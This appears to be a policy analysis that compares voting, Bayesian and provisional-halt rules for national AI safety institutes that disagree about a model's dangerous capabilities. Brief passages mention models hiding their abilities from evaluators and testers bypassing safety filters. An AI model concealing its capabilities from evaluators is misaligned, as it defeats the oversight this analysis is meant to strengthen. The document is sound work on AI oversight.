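Suppose each institute detects a real crossing with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm about a safe model with probability 0.1. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one institute's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

If the model has crossed the threshold, all three institutes miss it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so at least one raises an alarm with probability 0.992. If the model is safe, all three clear it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the any-one rule halts it needlessly with probability 0.271.

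Under majority rule, at least two of the three institutes must raise an alarm. The probability of this is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896 for a real crossing and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 for a safe model. If all three must raise an alarm, the probabilities fall to 0.8³ = 0.512 for a real crossing and 0.1³ = 0.001 for a safe model.

To compare the rules, let a needless halt cost 1 and a missed crossing cost *C*. If one model in ten has really crossed the threshold, then

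expected cost = 0.1 × (chance of a miss) × *C* + 0.9 × (chance of a needless halt).

| Rule | Catches a real crossing | Halts a safe model | Expected cost | If *C* = 10 | If *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one halts | 0.992 | 0.271 | 0.0008*C* + 0.2439 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Majority halts | 0.896 | 0.028 | 0.0104*C* + 0.0252 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| Only unanimity halts | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.0488*C* + 0.0009 | 0.49 | 4.88 |
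| A lead institute decides | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.0200*C* + 0.0900 | 0.29 | 2.09 |

Majority rule has the lowest expected loss when *C* is between about 0.6 and about 23. It ties with unanimity at the lower value and with the any-one rule at the upper value, above which the any-one rule has the lowest expected loss. Deferring to a lead institute that is no more accurate than the others never has the lowest expected loss, because a majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

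Suppose a needless halt costs $1 billion in lost sales and delayed benefits, and a pandemic costs $10 trillion. If releasing a model that has crossed the threshold carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, a missed crossing costs $10 billion on average, and halting only when a majority of evaluators find a crossing costs the least. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average cost is $100 billion, and one evaluator's finding should be enough to halt the release. Evaluators can't yet tell these two probabilities apart. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a numerical limit from expected harm and found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support one.

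The result also depends on what share of models have actually crossed the threshold. If only one in a hundred has, the any-one rule is best only when *C* exceeds about 250. If one in ten has and *C* is above about 820, even three clearances don't justify a release, and the institutes would need better tests before anyone could sell the model.

### Committees, hierarchies and majority votes

Economists have studied the same choice in companies and committees. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) started from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", where any one member can approve it.

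Two years later, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees of *n* members that accept a project if at least *k* approve. Approving a project corresponds to clearing a model, so a hierarchy amounts to the any-one-halts rule and a polyarchy to the rule that only unanimity halts. They found majority rule optimal if members are equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would on average neither gain nor lose money. A committee should demand unanimous approval when

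*β* ≥ *r* × *q*^(*n* − 1).

Here *β* is the expected loss from accepting bad projects divided by the expected gain from accepting good ones. A member is *q* times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one, and *r* times as likely to reject a good project as a bad one. In the AI example *q* is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, *r* is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and *β* is 0.1*C*/0.9. The formula again switches to the any-one rule at a *C* of about 23.

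Under majority rule, the institutes could test in turn and stop as soon as two agreed. With the rates above, the third institute would have to test only about 19 per cent of models. This would reduce the work for scarce specialists, but it would take longer than having all three institutes test at once.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share the same goals, are equally skilled and report only yes or no. They also treat each member's error rates as fixed, although they recognized in an earlier paper that an organization's structure affects the mistakes people make. An institute might demand more proof before raising an alarm if it knew that its alarm alone would stop a launch. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on their work, found that hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. This counts against both extreme rules unless one kind of mistake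 is far worse than the other.

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet made the best-known argument for majority voting. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that he assumed voters err independently and all have the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With five institutes instead of three, majority rule would catch 94 per cent of real crossings and halt fewer than 1 per cent of safe models. The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct, so it doesn't help when institutes disagree only about how much risk is acceptable.

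### Shared errors

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. AI institutes often use the same public tests and read the same documents from the developer, so they can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to one another. If they shared all their errors, all three would always give the same verdict, and every voting rule would catch 80 per cent of crossings and halt 10 per cent of safe models, just as one institute would.

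Suppose instead that the institutes share a single result half the time and err independently the rest. Majority rule then catches 84.8 per cent of crossings and halts 6.4 per cent of safe models. The best rule still changes at the same values of *C*, but the gain over a single institute is half as large.

*Theoria* (2026) tested three AI checkers on answers to difficult exam questions and compared several rules for certifying an answer as correct. When all three had to approve, 97.0 per cent of the certified answers matched the exam's answer key, but only 36 per cent of the questions received a certified answer. When one approval was enough, the figures were 89.3 and 76 per cent. Majority rule gave 93.6 and 59 per cent. The best single checker did almost as well as the majority, with seven wrong answers out of 105 certified, against seven out of 109.

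Majority voting works badly for dangers that most institutes don't yet know how to find, because Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is usually right, can also fail. If a model has an unusual ability that is hard to draw out, or hides what it can do, each of three institutes might detect it only 30 per cent of the time. A majority would then catch it 22 per cent of the time, less often than one institute alone, while the any-one rule would catch it 66 per cent of the time.

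Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with more defensible assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible. This is a good reason to add an institute with its own methods, but a much weaker reason to add one that will rerun another institute's test.

### The unilateralist's curse and free choice of evaluator

If each institute rules only for its own market, the model goes on sale somewhere unless all three object. A model that has crossed the threshold therefore reaches at least one market with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, even though each institute is right 80 per cent of the time. So separate rulings are no better than the unanimity rule at protecting the world from a danger that crosses borders.

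Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model, *N* people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want the best for everyone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that somebody takes it is

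1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If errors are normally distributed and an action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, the chance *p* that one person wrongly judges it worthwhile is about 16 per cent. With four people judging independently, the chance that at least one acts is about half. This can happen even when everyone is careful and unselfish, because the most optimistic person decides for the group.

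A free choice of evaluator has the same effect. If a developer can take its model to three institutes in turn and release it as soon as one clears it, the developer has to stop only when all three find that the model has crossed the threshold. Such a voluntary system catches just 51 per cent of real crossings. With ten institutes, the figure falls to 11 per cent. If the developer had to accept the verdict of the first institute it chose, and all the institutes were equally strict, the figure would be 80 per cent.

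The curse also works in reverse. When any one member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Under the any-one rule, ten independent institutes would together halt 65 per cent of safe models. The rule is tolerable with three careful institutes, but it would halt far too many safe models if every country with an institute could use it.

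Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, or become more cautious about acting alone, knowing that others could act too. They can also let an agreed person decide, even one picked for an irrelevant reason such as being the tallest. Letting one person decide removes the group's bias towards acting but leaves that person's errors uncorrected. The world's reliance on the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash had this weakness. In a simulation with five people, a majority vote did nearly as well as deciding with perfect knowledge.

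If countries settle a conflict by vote, they must decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a risky climate project. Four promise to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth. By the same reasoning, the United States should have a vote on an American model only if it would enforce a result that went against it. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for including people who could not take the action themselves but would suffer from it. That would give a vote to countries without frontier developers.

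They admit that history may not support their advice, since much progress came from dissenters whom a majority would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that objection in full. The objection is persuasive when applied to whistleblowers and scientists with unpopular ideas, but less so when applied to a release of model weights, which nobody can undo.

### Weighing findings instead of counting them

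All these voting rules treat every finding as equally informative. Bayes' theorem shows how to weigh them instead. Start with the odds that the model has crossed the threshold. Each finding multiplies those odds by

(chance of this finding if the model has crossed) / (chance of this finding if it has not).

With the original rates, an alarm multiplies the odds that a model has crossed the threshold by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a clearance multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If one model in ten has crossed, the starting odds are 1 to 9. One alarm and two clearances change them to 1/9 × 8 × 0.22², or about 0.044, so the split result lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

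Now suppose the alarm is a working attack on a test network, and the other institutes have checked its logs. Such a demonstration is rarely a mistake, but an institute may miss the ability just because its elicitation was poor. If each institute detects such an ability with probability 0.3 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.01, an alarm multiplies the odds of a crossing by 30 and a clearance multiplies them by 0.71. The same split now gives a 62 per cent probability of a crossing. Halting then does less expected harm than releasing the model if a missed crossing would do more than 0.6 times as much harm as a needless halt.

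Under a rule that the best-evidenced finding prevails, a verified demonstration of a capability should outweigh any number of failed attempts to elicit it, while an alarm based on a small study of novices should count for much less. Applying the rule requires estimates of each institute's error rates, and governments will argue over them. The institutes could measure some of these rates by testing models without knowing which ones a neutral laboratory had trained to have a harmless hidden ability.

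Demonstrated success should not have the same priority when the question is whether safeguards suffice. Skilled testers can probably get past almost any filter given enough time, so one successful bypass shows only that the filter is imperfect. Whoever rules on the question also has to consider how much skill and time the bypass took, what the tester got from the model, and whether weaker models already provide the same help. Other institutes' failures are evidence here. If two expert teams tried for weeks without success, the safeguard may be good enough for a limited release, though perhaps not for a general one.

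If one institute clears a model because of its safeguards, that also does not refute another institute's alarm about the underlying model. The institutes' thresholds may differ as well. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if all the measurements were correct. Before applying any rule, the institutes should agree on one threshold and one version of the model.

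The ruling can differ by type of release. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that is 1 for public interface access, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. Suppose a missed crossing would do 50 times as much harm as a needless halt if the model were released publicly, but only 5 times as much if only vetted partners had access. With the original error rates, one alarm out of three should stop the public release but not the restricted one.

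### Unequal access and secret evidence

An institute that can test only the public version of a model, with its filters on, might detect a dangerous ability in the underlying model just 20 per cent of the time. If it votes alongside two institutes that have full access, the majority catches 70 per cent of real threshold crossings, fewer than either full-access institute would catch alone. The institute with limited access should therefore be able to raise an alarm, but its finding that a model is below the threshold should carry almost no weight.

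An institute with no access should abstain. If its silence counted as a clearance, the other two would both have to raise an alarm to halt the release, and the chance of catching a real crossing would fall from 90 to 64 per cent. A developer or a government could then influence the ruling by keeping one tester out. This is a practical concern, because UK AISI lost access to some new American models in September. A better rule would delay a release until a minimum number of institutes had full access.

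Some institutes will have better access for legal reasons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews treaty proposals, notes that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access or security clearance only on models from its own jurisdiction. That favours giving the home institute the lead if its access makes it much more accurate. Suppose the lead detects 95 per cent of crossings and halts 5 per cent of safe models, while the other two keep the original rates. Leaving the decision to the lead then gives a lower expected loss than a majority vote of three ordinary institutes when *C* is above about 4, and a lower expected loss than their any-one rule when *C* is below about 47. But this advantage disappears if the home government pressures its institute to clear domestic models.

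A classified finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold could justify a short halt, but not a lasting one unless specialists with security clearance from at least one other country had examined the test. If other countries had to accept such findings without seeing the evidence, one government could stop a foreign competitor's model by claiming to have secret evidence, but if they had to ignore them, they might miss the most serious dangers. A classified finding that a model is below the threshold should never override a finding that it has crossed it if other countries can check the evidence for the crossing.

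### Provisional halts and joint retests

A provisional halt lets institutes act on a single warning without treating it as final. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of evaluations pauses some of its research and development. Other developers learn of the dangerous ability and pause related work, and each resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds. A rule for conflicting findings would add a joint retest by the institutes that disagreed, perhaps under a joint panel.

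Suppose any one alarm triggers a provisional halt, and the retest then decides whether the halt stays. Suppose also that the retest catches 95 per cent of real crossings, wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms, and errs independently of the first tests. The rule would then catch 94 per cent of real crossings (0.992 × 0.95) and keep 1.4 per cent of safe models halted (0.271 × 0.05).

More than a quarter of safe models would still face a delay. If each delay does a tenth as much harm as a lasting halt, the total expected loss is 0.0058*C* + 0.0366. This is lower than under majority rule when *C* is above about 2.5, and lower than under the any-one rule when *C* is below about 42. The provisional halt therefore has the lowest expected loss of the three rules over a wide range that includes many plausible values of *C*.

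The provisional halt is no longer the best rule if the retest is no better than the original tests. If the retest had the original rates of 0.8 and 0.1, the halt would do worse than a simple majority vote at every value of *C*, because it would let one more fallible test overrule all the earlier ones. The institutes therefore have to find out why their results differed and improve the test, for example by pooling their best instructions and tools or recruiting more participants.

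Repeating a test can create false confidence, because the evaluator may make the same mistake twice. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring the same 2,160 task attempts by AI agents. When an AI judge scored an attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 per cent of attempts.

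The provisional halt is most useful for a finished model that is not yet on sale, because a halt cannot retrieve published weights and only a few governments could pause a training run.

### Time limits and appeals

A provisional halt is worth having only if it ends quickly. If the delay causes half as much loss as a lasting halt, instead of a tenth, this rule never produces the smallest loss in the calculation above. About 30 days would be a reasonable starting limit for hacking tests, which institutes can repeat quickly, but a new study of how novices perform in a laboratory could easily take longer.

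The institutes must also decide in advance what happens when the deadline passes, because either the developer or a hostile government might gain by stalling. The time limit should pause whenever the developer withholds access, and the halt should end if the institutes miss the deadline through their own fault. But if an institute has demonstrated the capability and other institutes have checked the logs, the halt should continue until the developer fixes the problem or shows that its safeguards are adequate.

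Appeals can weaken a rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a majority of institutes halts a model, and the developer can then request a completely new test by another institute, which has the same error rates and makes the final decision. The chance of halting a model that has crossed the threshold falls from 90 to 72 per cent, because the developer gets another chance to pass. Appeals also reduce needless halts from 2.8 to 0.3 per cent, but only developers would use them, and nobody would appeal against a mistaken clearance.

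The appeal body should instead check whether the institutes made an identifiable error, such as using the wrong version of the model, misreading a log or applying the wrong threshold. If the other institutes overrule one institute's alarm, that institute should have the same right to appeal as the developer. The appeal body should publish its reasons, and it needs a rule for cases it can't decide. In *Theoria*, a panel of four AI judges reviewed nine disputed answers, and at least three of the disputes ended without the three votes needed for a verdict.

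### What recent proposals say

No known proposal from 2025 or 2026 sets out what to do when national institutes reach conflicting findings about the same model, though a few come close. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty under which institutes would test models above a compute threshold during development, and governments would have to pause development if the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk. It also says that the institutes "should be convinced" that the model poses no such risk. Read strictly, that wording lets one unconvinced institute stop the model, while the pause requirement seems to depend on a collective finding of danger. The recommendations do not say which reading applies if the institutes disagree.

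*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the most detailed decision procedure. This draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and create a technical body under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would make new decisions by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

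That is a provisional measure with a time limit, though it concerns the treaty's rules and not a disputed test. Either country could also end a precaution by withholding its consent, a weakness that any AI panel should avoid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could check compliance with limits on research, deliberately leaves the design of the deciding body open as a political question.

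American proposals mostly concern what one government may do. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, would prohibit the release of a model that failed a mandatory review. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Either kind of national law could settle what happens in the United States but would not oblige another country to accept the result.

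A written rule for resolving split judgements exists for a much smaller task. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), two analysts usually checked separately whether developers' reports on chemical and biological tests met a set of reporting criteria. All three authors then discussed each disagreement to seek consensus and settled the few remaining cases by majority vote. They worked from the same documents and criteria, whereas national institutes usually do not.
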